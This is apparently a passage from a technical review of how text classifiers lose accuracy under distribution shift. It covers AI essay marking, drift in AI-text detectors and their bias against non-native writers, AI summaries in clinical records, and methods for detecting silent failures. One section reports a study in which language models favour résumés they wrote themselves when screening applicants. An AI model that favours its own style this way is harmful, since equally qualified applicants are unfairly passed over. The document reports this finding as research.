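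Newer models did better in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), which used essays from the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each essay, and the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.5 because each adds independent random error to the essay's true quality, a marker with no error would correlate with each at √0.5, or about 0.71, so a model with some error could still exceed 0.5. The English test had only eight questions, so it is weak evidence about other essays.

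### Did a change of style or population cause the errors?

None of this evidence shows that changes in students' writing style or in the student population caused the marking errors. In Texas, the rubric, the test and the marking method all changed within a year, and the rescoring figures are not broken down by how students wrote.

The comparison between universities is more relevant, because the models and prompts stayed the same while the students and assignments differed. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspected that the range of grades explained the differences in accuracy. Because the models compress marks toward the middle, they would be less accurate at a university with more very good and very bad essays.

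Corsi and colleagues later tested this by dividing the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge into two parts:

gap = Σ (difference in share × average error) + Σ (difference in error × average share)

The sums run over the grade bands. The first part is the effect of having more essays in the bands that the models mark badly, and the second is the effect of marking essays in the same band less accurately. The first part accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.1-mark gap. Among essays that human markers gave marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

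The models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on comparable grades, but the study could not establish why. The Manchester Metropolitan essays were all coursework, while the Cambridge essays were written in exams. The students may have written differently, the assignments may have been harder for a model to judge, or the human markers may have applied different standards or been less consistent. If examiners from each university marked a sample of the other's essays, the researchers could find out how much of the gap came from the human marks.

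## Changing human writing and the arrival of AI-written text

Documents can also change without a new form, code or rubric, because people's vocabulary, topics and habits change. Detectors of AI-written text, which are classifiers that score how likely it is that a machine wrote a document, are especially vulnerable to these changes. Teachers and editors act on their scores. Developers usually train detectors on human writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since later text may be partly AI-written, so the examples of human writing get older every year.

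### Human writing from 2010 to 2020

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, measured how old training examples affect a detector by pretending that language models had become common just after 2010. They trained the detector on sentences from scientific abstracts of 2010 and on AI rewrites of such abstracts, then tested it on later years. Its false positive rate, the share of human sentences it labelled as AI-written, rose gradually from 14.1 per cent for 2010 to 26.6 per cent for 2020.

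A widely used method for estimating the share of AI-written text in a collection also made larger errors on newer text. It estimated that 2.3 per cent of sentences were AI-written in 2010 and 15.1 per cent in 2020, although the true share was presumably close to zero in both years. Scientific topics also changed over the decade, so the increase cannot be attributed to style alone. The tests used single sentences, so the error rates do not apply to whole documents.

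Retraining on recent human writing would help, but text that is both recent and certainly human is expensive to obtain. Ren and colleagues instead used test-time adaptation, which updates a classifier with the unlabelled documents it receives in use. Their main method works like this:

1. Collect texts that are known to be AI-written and an unlabelled batch from the year in question.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
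3. Estimate the share of AI text in the batch. Suppose 20 per cent of the known AI texts and 6 per cent of the batch score above some high threshold. If almost no human text scores that high, the AI share is about 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent.
4. Set aside the highest-scoring 30 per cent of the batch, treat the rest as human, retrain, and repeat the estimate.

The adapted detector recognised 90.2 per cent of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8 per cent from 2020, but it was worse at detecting AI text. The known AI texts were also rewrites of human abstracts from the same year as the batch, and outside a simulation, developers could not be sure that the abstracts they gave a model to rewrite were human.

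Current estimates of AI use depend on the detection method. When the researchers trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the ordinary detector estimated more than three times as much growth in AI use as the adapted one. Nobody knows the true figure, but the estimate from Pangram, a commercial detector, was close to the adapted detector's, which suggests that a large, professionally trained model can cope with the drift so far.

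AI writing changes too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues used it to generate abstracts, and the detector Pangram classified only 34 per cent of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram had reported at the time that it caught 99.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's text. The researchers suggest that the length of their texts or their unusual prompt might explain the difference. A new version of Pangram in May did much better on the abstracts.

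Retraining can't help if human and AI writing become too similar. Let TV be the total variation distance between them, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. Then for every detector

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

If the total variation distance between human and AI-written text fell to 0.4, no detector could exceed 70 per cent accuracy on an equal mix of the two. Ren and colleagues could still separate them almost perfectly with suitable training data, so current failures come mainly from outdated training examples.

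### One person's style over ten years

Individual writers' styles also change over time. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, studied authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They collected stories, reviews and forum posts from 2004 to 2025 from a German fan-fiction site and grouped pairs of texts by the time between them. Pairs by different authors had the same time gaps as pairs by the same author, so a model couldn't use the gap as a clue.

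For reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 when the two texts were less than a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine to ten years apart. For forum posts, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Guessing would score about 0.5, so on reviews the models lost about half their advantage over guessing. Much of the loss appeared soon after the first year. Some of it may be due to changes in subject, because a fan may review one series this year and another ten years later. The researchers paired reviews of different stories to limit this, but kept the topical words in the texts.

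Researchers looked for a change in writing on a fan site after ChatGPT by training classifiers on texts from three periods and testing them on a fourth. Texts from 2023 to 2025 were not consistently harder to classify than older ones, and for reviews they were the easiest. This is only weak evidence that AI has left the site's writing unchanged, because nobody had labelled which texts involved AI. If few fans used it, the test would not have found an effect.

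### A high AUROC with a threshold that fails

A detector that might lead to an accusation of cheating has to produce very few false alarms. Researchers therefore often report how much AI text a detector catches when its false positive rate is 1 per cent. Shen, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, 2026) used this measure to test fine-tuned RoBERTa models on unfamiliar text. In the main experiment, they trained a model on nine of the ten kinds of text in the MAGE collection and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. They also trained models on one collection and tested them on another.

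| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | MAGE, same kinds of text | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| Nine kinds of text in MAGE | The tenth kind (average of ten tests) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| MIRAGE | MIRAGE | 0.976 | 78.4% |
| MIRAGE | FAID, a collection of academic writing | 0.920 | 4.2% |

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, not on their values. If every human text in a new domain scored between 0.96 and 0.98 and every AI text scored 0.99, AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 would flag every text. The real scores came close to this. Of 5,000 human texts from unfamiliar domains, 60.4 per cent scored at least 0.95. If 50 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, a detector with this false positive rate would wrongly flag about 574 of the other 950. Even if it also caught all 50 AI essays, only 8 per cent of the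 essays it flagged would be AI-written.

A school could raise the threshold, but it would need human essays of the same kind to know by how much. The figure of 58.8 per cent already assumes a threshold that fits the new domain. The school could not spot the errors from the scores, because 99.4 per cent of the scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and these confident predictions were right only 69 per cent of the time. Nearly all the confident errors were human texts that the detector classified as AI-written.

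In other cases, no threshold works well. If 2 per cent of human texts outscore every AI text and the rest are in the right order, AUROC is still 0.98. But keeping false alarms to 1 per cent requires a threshold so high that the detector catches no AI text. Something similar probably happened with the model that Shen and colleagues trained on MIRAGE, which had an AUROC of 0.920 on academic writing but caught only 4.2 per cent of the AI text.

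### Writers working in a second language

False alarms can also fall more heavily on some writers than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) gave seven detectors 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

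The researchers' explanation was perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) ]

Text has low perplexity when a language model can easily predict each token. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so may the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary. When ChatGPT enriched the word choices in the TOEFL essays, the share flagged as AI-written fell to 12 per cent. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose to 57 per cent. These results show that vocabulary affects the detectors, but they are poor evidence about false alarms. ChatGPT had written part of every edited essay, so flagging a simplified American essay was arguably not a mistake.

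The study was also small, and it compared writers who differed in age, country and assignment as well as first language. Later work supports the general concern that detectors respond to simple writing. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024) found that a detector trained on scientific abstracts often mistook easy-to-read student essays for AI text. Another of their detectors, which relied heavily on punctuation and whitespace, fell from an F1 of 0.99 on familiar abstracts to 0.33 on a different collection. A program could score about 0.33 by giving every text the same answer on a test split evenly between human and AI writing.

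In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) challenged the perplexity explanation. Czech essays by non-native speakers had higher perplexity than those by native schoolchildren, probably because mistakes in a language with so many word endings make text harder to predict. Three kinds of detector showed no systematic bias against the non-native writers.

A fine-tuned encoder seemed to classify native children's essays more accurately (71.6 per cent correct) than non-native ones (52.4 per cent). But the children's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but have a different character code. Replacing them with ordinary spaces reduced accuracy on the children's essays to 42.4 per cent, below the figure for the non-native essays.

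Al Ali and colleagues also ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on Liang and colleagues' original essays. It flagged 23 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap is much smaller than in 2023 but still large. Perplexity had almost no correlation with the detector's scores, so it did not explain the gap. The essays have been public since 2023, so developers could have used them to improve their detectors. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts of under 300 words, but Turnitin was assessing its own product.

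A larger study avoids comparing different writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in its original version and as revised by a professional editor. The topic and author were therefore the same in both versions. For documents from before 2023, a detector trained on MAGE flagged 16.7 per cent of the originals and 7.6 per cent of the edited versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's token probabilities, went the other way, from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. (The paper gives different sizes for these changes elsewhere, but the same directions.)

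This supports Liang and colleagues' broader claim that detectors respond to style. It also shows that more polished English does not reliably protect a writer from false positives, although their vocabulary experiment had seemed to suggest that it did. The comparison included no native writers, so it does not measure a gap between native and non-native writers. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across 13 detectors, partly because the researchers put all the detectors on one scale with a single threshold. They tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.

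Editing changed the scores much less in documents from 2023 to 2025. For the detector trained on MAGE, the average change shrank from −0.130 to −0.031. This may be because authors had polished their drafts with AI before sending them to the editors, though the mix of documents may also have changed.

### AI-written summaries in patients' records

AI-written text can also affect models that were never meant to detect it. The classifier in the earlier two-cue example relied on the difference between casual and formal messages, which could disappear if patients had a chatbot write for them. To test separately whether AI wording itself harms performance, researchers need AI and human texts with the same content.

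Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, made this comparison with 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records that predates AI-written notes. A language model, Gemma 4, read the notes from each admission and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. The researchers compared its text with the version that a clinician had written. They then inserted extra notes, which made up between 5 and 50 per cent of the final record:

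- summaries of the earlier notes, written by another model, Qwen3.8
- text copied from the earlier notes
- standard boilerplate with no facts about the patient
- the copied text again, reworded by Qwen3.8 with its content unchanged

The copies reworded by Qwen are the control for AI wording, because they differ from the copied text only in wording and from the AI summaries mainly in content. The table shows the differences in ROUGE-L, a score out of 100 for how much of the clinician's word sequence the new text shares, and in accuracy, which a language model rated from 1 to 5.

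| Inserted share of record | ROUGE-L: reworded minus copied | ROUGE-L: AI summary minus reworded | Accuracy: reworded minus copied | Accuracy: AI summary minus reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| 25% | −0.07 | −0.59 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.92 | −0.01 | −0.35 |

Rewording had almost no effect on the output, even though it changed the wording substantially. The AI summaries made the output worse, lowering ROUGE-L for all seven models that took them as input. The harm therefore came from the summaries' content, such as which findings they selected and repeated, rather than from AI wording.

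The harm was modest, about half the usual variation between two runs on the same record. When the record contained AI summaries, the models also wrote more and made more claims that weren't in the clinician's version, but hardly more that contradicted it. Part of the lower score may therefore reflect padding rather than false statements. Qwen3.8 both wrote the inserted summaries and rated accuracy, so the ratings are less independent than they look.

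A second experiment kept the AI wording fixed and changed one fact. Qwen reworded a passage from the record, then produced another version that mentioned an extra diagnosis as a possibility. Gemma's summary included the extra diagnosis in 24.6 per cent of cases when it often accompanied the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 per cent when it rarely did. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported, so some of the repetitions were probably reasonable.

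### Models that prefer their own résumés

Research on hiring seems to point the other way. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tended to prefer résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or other models, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Some of this preference may be justified, since a rewrite can make a person's experience clearer. That explanation is less convincing when a model prefers its own version to another model's.

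Both results can be true because the tasks are different. A model that summarises a patient's stay has to report what happened, and a reworded note still describes the same events. A model that screens applicants has to choose between documents, and if two applicants have the same qualifications, wording may be the only difference between their résumés. If a model scored résumés out of 10 and added 0.2 for its own style, it would rarely rank a weak candidate above a strong one, but it would break ties in favour of résumés written in that style.

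The clinical study also did not test whether a model favours its own wording, because only Gemma read the control text that Qwen had reworded. Qwen did read its own summaries in another part of the study, and they lowered its ROUGE-L by about as much as they lowered Gemma's.

Triage that ranks patients' messages by comparing them in pairs is more like hiring than summarising. A patient who had the clinic's own model polish a message might move ahead of someone equally ill who wrote without help. Neither study tested this, but a clinic could have its model reword half of a set of old messages and check whether the reworded ones move up the queue.

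## Why the loss goes unnoticed, and how to detect it

A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that produces no error message and no visible change in routine reports. Ordinary software often stops or prints a warning when it receives the wrong type of input. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, because they depend heavily on properties of their inputs that developers rarely check. A text classifier accepts any string of characters, so it scores a message in unfamiliar slang just as it scores any other message.

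Operators can add rules that the data must satisfy, one of the techniques that *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews. A rule might require that the field for the patient's message is not empty. This would catch a renamed field but not a new way of writing in the same field.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent. The sample is small and probably undercounts silent failures, because people can't report failures they haven't noticed.

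### Why routine figures may not change

The triage model in the earlier two-cue example relied more on casual style than on symptoms, and its accuracy fell sharply when style stopped predicting urgency. If half of the messages are still casual, the clinic's figures change as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (requires labels) | 95% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 95% | 88% |
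| Share of messages flagged | 50% | 50% |

Mean confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the label it chooses. The model is 99.1 per cent confident when the two cues agree and 77.0 per cent confident when they disagree. After the change, they disagree in half of the messages, so mean confidence is 88 per cent. An operator might reasonably conclude that a few more messages are ambiguous. Confidence can also stay very high, as it did when Shen and colleagues tested AI-text detectors on unfamiliar writing.

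Correct labels would reveal the loss, but they often arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation. Outcomes were available after one to three days for a system that predicted which inpatients would need intensive care, but took two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. The outpatient system made about 4,000 to 5,000 predictions a month, so after a fault began, it could make nearly 10,000 before staff had all the outcomes from the first day.

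Some labels are never collected. If nurses phone the patients whose messages the model flags and nobody checks the rest, the clinic learns about false alarms but not about misses. In the earlier example of a redesigned form, the number of missed urgent messages doubled, but nurses who saw only flagged messages would have found that the share of correct flags had risen slightly, from 82 to 84 per cent.

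Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, warn that a successful tool leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. If a model correctly identifies 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and early treatment saves 60 of them, the records will contain 60 apparent false alarms. Retraining on those records could make the model stop flagging patients with the same warning signs.

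An overall average can hide a local failure. If a classifier is 95 per cent accurate at each of ten clinics of equal size, and a new form lowers accuracy at one of them to 75 per cent, overall accuracy falls only to 93 per cent. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic posts, criticises monitoring methods that treat a change as a property of the whole stream of documents. It adds checks on harmful content and on the model's risk of error.

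An average can also get worse when the model performs almost as well as before on its original population. Davis and colleagues tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In February 2021, the median number of patients that staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from 19 to 136, after the hospital started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. For the original group, the number was only 22.

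Davis and colleagues point out that staff may notice a failing tool before any statistical monitor detects it. But staff are less likely to notice missed cases if they work from a list the model has already sorted.

### Comparing old and new documents

Without labels, an operator can still check whether the documents have changed. A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single number per document, such as its length, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_old(z) be the share of old documents with a value of at most *z*, and F_new(z) the share of new ones. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

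Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Text has thousands of possible features, and testing only one may miss the change. Another approach is to test for a change with a domain classifier, the kind mentioned earlier that learns to tell old documents from new ones:

1. Collect equal numbers of old and new documents, and split each set in half.
2. Train the domain classifier on the first halves, with "old" and "new" as the labels.
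3. Test it on the second halves.
4. Calculate how likely its accuracy would be if it were guessing. If it classified 120 of 200 documents correctly, for example, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be about 0.3 per cent.

Reading the documents that the domain classifier most confidently labels "new" can help staff identify what changed. For example, the same heading may appear in all of them.

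Both methods assume that the documents in each sample are independent. Clinical notes often break this assumption because staff copy text from one note to the next. Neither method assumes anything about the labels, so neither can show by itself whether accuracy has changed.

The choice of old documents to compare with new ones matters too. Paiva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*, recommend splitting health data into periods and comparing consecutive ones. This works well for detecting sudden changes, such as a new record system. But if the share of casual messages rises by one percentage point a month, consecutive months will not look very different, while a comparison with the training data will show a growing gap.

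Frequent testing produces false alarms. An operator who tests 20 features every day for 30 days at the 5 per cent level runs 600 tests and should expect about 30 alarms even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.00008. In a simulation of 30-day monitoring, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the tests less sensitive to real changes.

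### Tracking the model's outputs

It is often easier to compare the classifier's scores than the documents. In the two-cue example, the score for urgency has only four possible values:

| Score | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40.75% | 25% |
| 0.77 | 9.25% | 25% |
| 0.23 | 9.25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 40.75% | 25% |

The largest gap between the cumulative shares is about 0.16. With 500 messages from each period, any gap above about 0.09 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the test would very probably detect the change. Counting flags would miss it, because half of the scores are above 0.5 in both periods.

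Rabanser and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments with images. They altered two standard datasets by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one category, and measured how often each method detected the change.

| Method | Detected with 100 new images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Compare the labels it chose | 22% | 46% | 57% |
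| Train a domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Changes that affected only part of the data were harder to detect. When the researchers compared scores using 1,000 new images, they detected 84 per cent of changes that affected every image and 54 per cent of those that affected a tenth of the images. A new form at one clinic in ten would also affect only part of the data. The experiments did not include text, so the percentages do not transfer directly to text classifiers.

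Tracking outputs has a firmer theoretical basis under label shift. If the texts typical of each label stay the same, and the model flags urgent messages at a different rate from routine ones, then any change in the share of urgent messages will change the share flagged. An operator can even calculate the new share. The invented triage model flagged 90 per cent of urgent messages and 2.2 per cent of others. If it now flags 4 per cent of all messages, the share that are urgent is

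(0.040 − 0.022) / (0.90 − 0.022) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. The calculation fails if a change of style has altered the two rates. In the two-cue example, it would conclude that half of the messages are urgent and that accuracy is still 95 per cent.

### Harmless alarms and harmful changes without an alarm

A statistically significant change can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model to recognise objects photographed from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. The researchers also detected a harmless shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. If a clinic added its new address to every note, the tests would likewise detect a harmless change.

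The opposite case, in which accuracy falls but the scores don't change, is more dangerous. In the two-cue example, suppose the clinic publishes advice on which symptoms to report, and the symptom cue's reliability rises from 85 to 95 per cent while the style cue's falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The cues still agree in 81.5 per cent of messages, and each combination of the two is as common as before. The distribution of scores, the mean confidence and the share of messages flagged therefore stay the same. But the model still follows style when the cues disagree, so its accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent.

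No test of the cues or the scores could detect this change, however many messages it compared. The same is true when a clinic starts counting fever during chemotherapy as urgent, because that changes the correct labels but not the messages.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This focuses labelling on the data that has changed, but it can exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy, since the most unusual documents may be harder to classify than the rest. And if every new note carries the same new address, the domain classifier's scores do little to show which notes to label.

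### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy from unlabelled documents. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, 2022) proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Unless the classifier is restricted in some way, its accuracy on the new data can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and the assumptions about the shift together determine P(Y|X) in the new data.

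Suppose a clinic uses a classifier that flags every message mentioning a serious symptom. It used to flag 260 of every 1,000 messages, and now it flags 500. The clinic knows nothing else about the new messages. The table gives the old results and three possible explanations for the increase.

| Explanation | Flagged, urgent | Flagged, routine | Not flagged, urgent | Not flagged, routine | Accuracy |
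|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old messages | 180 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 90% |
| Covariate shift | 346 | 154 | 14 | 486 | 83% |
| Label shift | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Concept shift | 180 | 320 | 20 | 480 | 66% |

Under covariate shift, a message that mentions a symptom is as likely to be urgent as before. Under label shift, more patients are urgently ill, but urgent and routine patients each mention symptoms as often as before. In the concept-shift example, the patients are the same, but a new form asks everyone about symptoms and more of the routine patients say yes. The unlabelled messages fit all three explanations, so the clinic needs other information, such as when the form changed, to choose between them.

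The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's mean confidence, which assumes that the model is still well calibrated on the new documents. Garg and colleagues developed an alternative called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Run the model on old labelled documents that it did not train on. Suppose it is right on 95 per cent of them.
2. Record the model's confidence in each answer.
3. Choose the confidence threshold that 5 per cent of these documents fall below, to match the 5 per cent error rate.
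4. Run the model on the new documents. The share that falls below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

If 12 per cent of the new documents fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 88 per cent. The method assumes only that this share still equals the error rate after the shift; the documents below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

The researchers compared several methods on many image collections and two text collections, using DistilBERT, a small encoder, for the text. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

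| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| Mean confidence, recalibrated on old data | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| ATC | 1.6 | 7.1 |

ATC had the smallest error on both. But with an average error of 7 points, an operator can't reliably tell whether accuracy has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent. On images, the errors were larger when the new data contained kinds of objects absent from the training data.

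Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC gives the right estimate in an artificial problem similar to the two-cue example. There, the content cue always points to the correct label, though sometimes only weakly, so the cues disagree only when style is misleading. Suppose style misleads in 5 per cent of the old messages and the model gets 60 per cent of those wrong, for an overall error of 3 per cent. ATC then sets its threshold so that 60 per cent of these messages fall below it. If style later misleads in half of all messages, 30 per cent of all messages fall below the threshold, which matches the model's new error rate.

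This proof does not cover the original two-cue example, in which the content cue is wrong 15 per cent of the time. When the cues disagree in that example, the style cue is usually right in training and usually wrong after the change, but the model's confidence stays the same.

If tiny random differences between the scores allow ATC to set a threshold among the messages where the cues disagree, about 27 per cent of those messages will fall below it. After the change, this gives an estimated error of 13.5 per cent, or an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. That is slightly better than the mean-confidence estimate of 88 per cent, but still far above the true accuracy of 50 per cent.

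Another approach is to compare the classifier with other models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that relying only on a classifier's outputs is risky because a shift amplifies its biases. They add a general-purpose foundation model, adjust its confidence to match the classifier's, and combine the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident model. They then estimate the classifier's performance from how closely it agrees with the combined predictions.

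A second model could help detect the loss in the two-cue example. If it used only symptoms, it would agree with the original on 81.5 per cent of messages before the change and 50 per cent after. This works only because the second model does not share the original's dependence on style.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to decide when to raise an alarm. The paper reports few false alarms under harmless shifts, and tests the method on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records. But disagreement is a weak signal if the models have all learned the same shortcut. For example, two well-trained copies of the two-cue model would agree on every message, both before and after the change.

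### Does measured shift give early warning?

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. For each year, they trained models to predict in-hospital deaths from patients' characteristics and from diagnosis and procedure codes, then tested those models on all twelve years. They also measured, without using the models, how much the data differed between years.

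They then grouped the years twice, once by similarity of the data and once by similarity of the models' performance. In the main comparison, the data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and the random forests' recall split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two groupings matched in 11 of 12 years (p = 0.02). Models generally did better when their training and test years were both before or both after the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters to make the two systems comparable.

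The p-value makes the match look more surprising than it is. The test treats the years as independent, but neighbouring years usually resemble each other. If the data and the performance each split once into two blocks of years at a random point, the two splits would fall within a year of each other about 26 per cent of the time. Coincidence is less likely than that here, because the known change of coding system gives a reason for both splits to fall around 2015.

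The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a large administrative change affected both the data and the models. It does not show that the shift in the data gave early warning, because the researchers analysed all the years together and did not test whether the shift could have been detected before performance fell. In the main comparison, the break in the data came a year after the break in performance. This is weak evidence about which changed first, because the hospital's privacy protections left the year of each admission uncertain by up to a year either way.

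Kopanitsa's study is closer to routine monitoring, because the four systems were already in clinical use and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation. Besides AUROC, it measured the calibration slope, which compares predicted and actual risks on a log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90 per cent would mean an actual risk of 83 per cent, and a predicted risk of 10 per cent would mean an actual risk of 17 per cent.

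| System | AUROC in validation | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope in validation | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcomes after scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

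In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months, while AUROC hardly changed. An operator who tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem later. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUROC fell by 0.03 over the same period, while its calibration slope of 0.95 was statistically compatible with perfect calibration.

Measuring calibration also requires the true outcomes, so it can't give a warning before they are known. Kopanitsa therefore looked at immediately available signals, mainly how many of a model's inputs were missing and how late the data arrived. Both were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. These signals also tended to change before or during the decline in performance.

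These signals are useful, but the study can't show how often they would raise a false alarm. All four systems deteriorated, so there was no stable system in which to check whether missing data also increased without performance falling. Two measures that drift steadily over the same two years can also be associated without one causing the other. The systems also used mostly structured data and measurements from scans rather than text. A count of missing inputs would rise if software could no longer find a renamed heading, but it would not change if patients filled in the same box in a different style.

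### Labelling a random sample

The most direct way to detect a loss of accuracy is to label a random sample of recent documents, including those that the model did not flag. This needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Let p₀ be the usual accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy that the operator wants to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to p₁), the approximate sample size is

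n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

For a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, the numerator is 0.611 and the denominator is 0.05, so *n* is about 150. The operator would raise an alarm at 13 or more errors in 150 documents. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact chances differ slightly from the targets. The chance of a false alarm is 4 per cent, and the chance of detecting the fall is 75 per cent.

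A large loss can be detected with very few labels. In the two-cue example, where accuracy fell from 95 to 50 per cent, ten labelled messages would be enough, because three or more errors in ten would occur about 1 per cent of the time before the change and 95 per cent of the time after it. Detecting a small loss takes many more labels, about 820 for a fall from 95 to 93 per cent.

For the same reason, sampling each clinic separately can require fewer documents. If accuracy at one of ten clinics falls to 75 per cent, the service would need about 820 documents to detect the resulting two-point fall in overall accuracy. If it instead checked 20 documents from the affected clinic and raised an alarm at four or more errors, it would have a 77 per cent chance of detecting the local fall. Testing all ten clinics this way takes 200 documents, with about a 15 per cent chance of at least one false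 alarm when nothing has changed.

Accuracy may be the wrong target if urgent messages are rare. Detecting a rise in the false negative rate from 10 to 20 per cent requires about 69 urgent messages. To find that many, the clinic has to label about 690 random messages if a tenth are urgent, or about 3,450 if only 2 per cent are. Davis and colleagues warn that small organisations may not have enough cases to tell a real decline from noise, and suggest that they explore sharing the work of monitoring.

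Repeated audits also produce false alarms. A monthly sample of 150 with the 13-error rule has about a 38 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking a second sample after each alarm would remove most of these, at the cost of missing more real declines. The operator also has to decide how large a loss matters. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) includes this choice in its alarm rule:

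running risk > usual risk + tolerance

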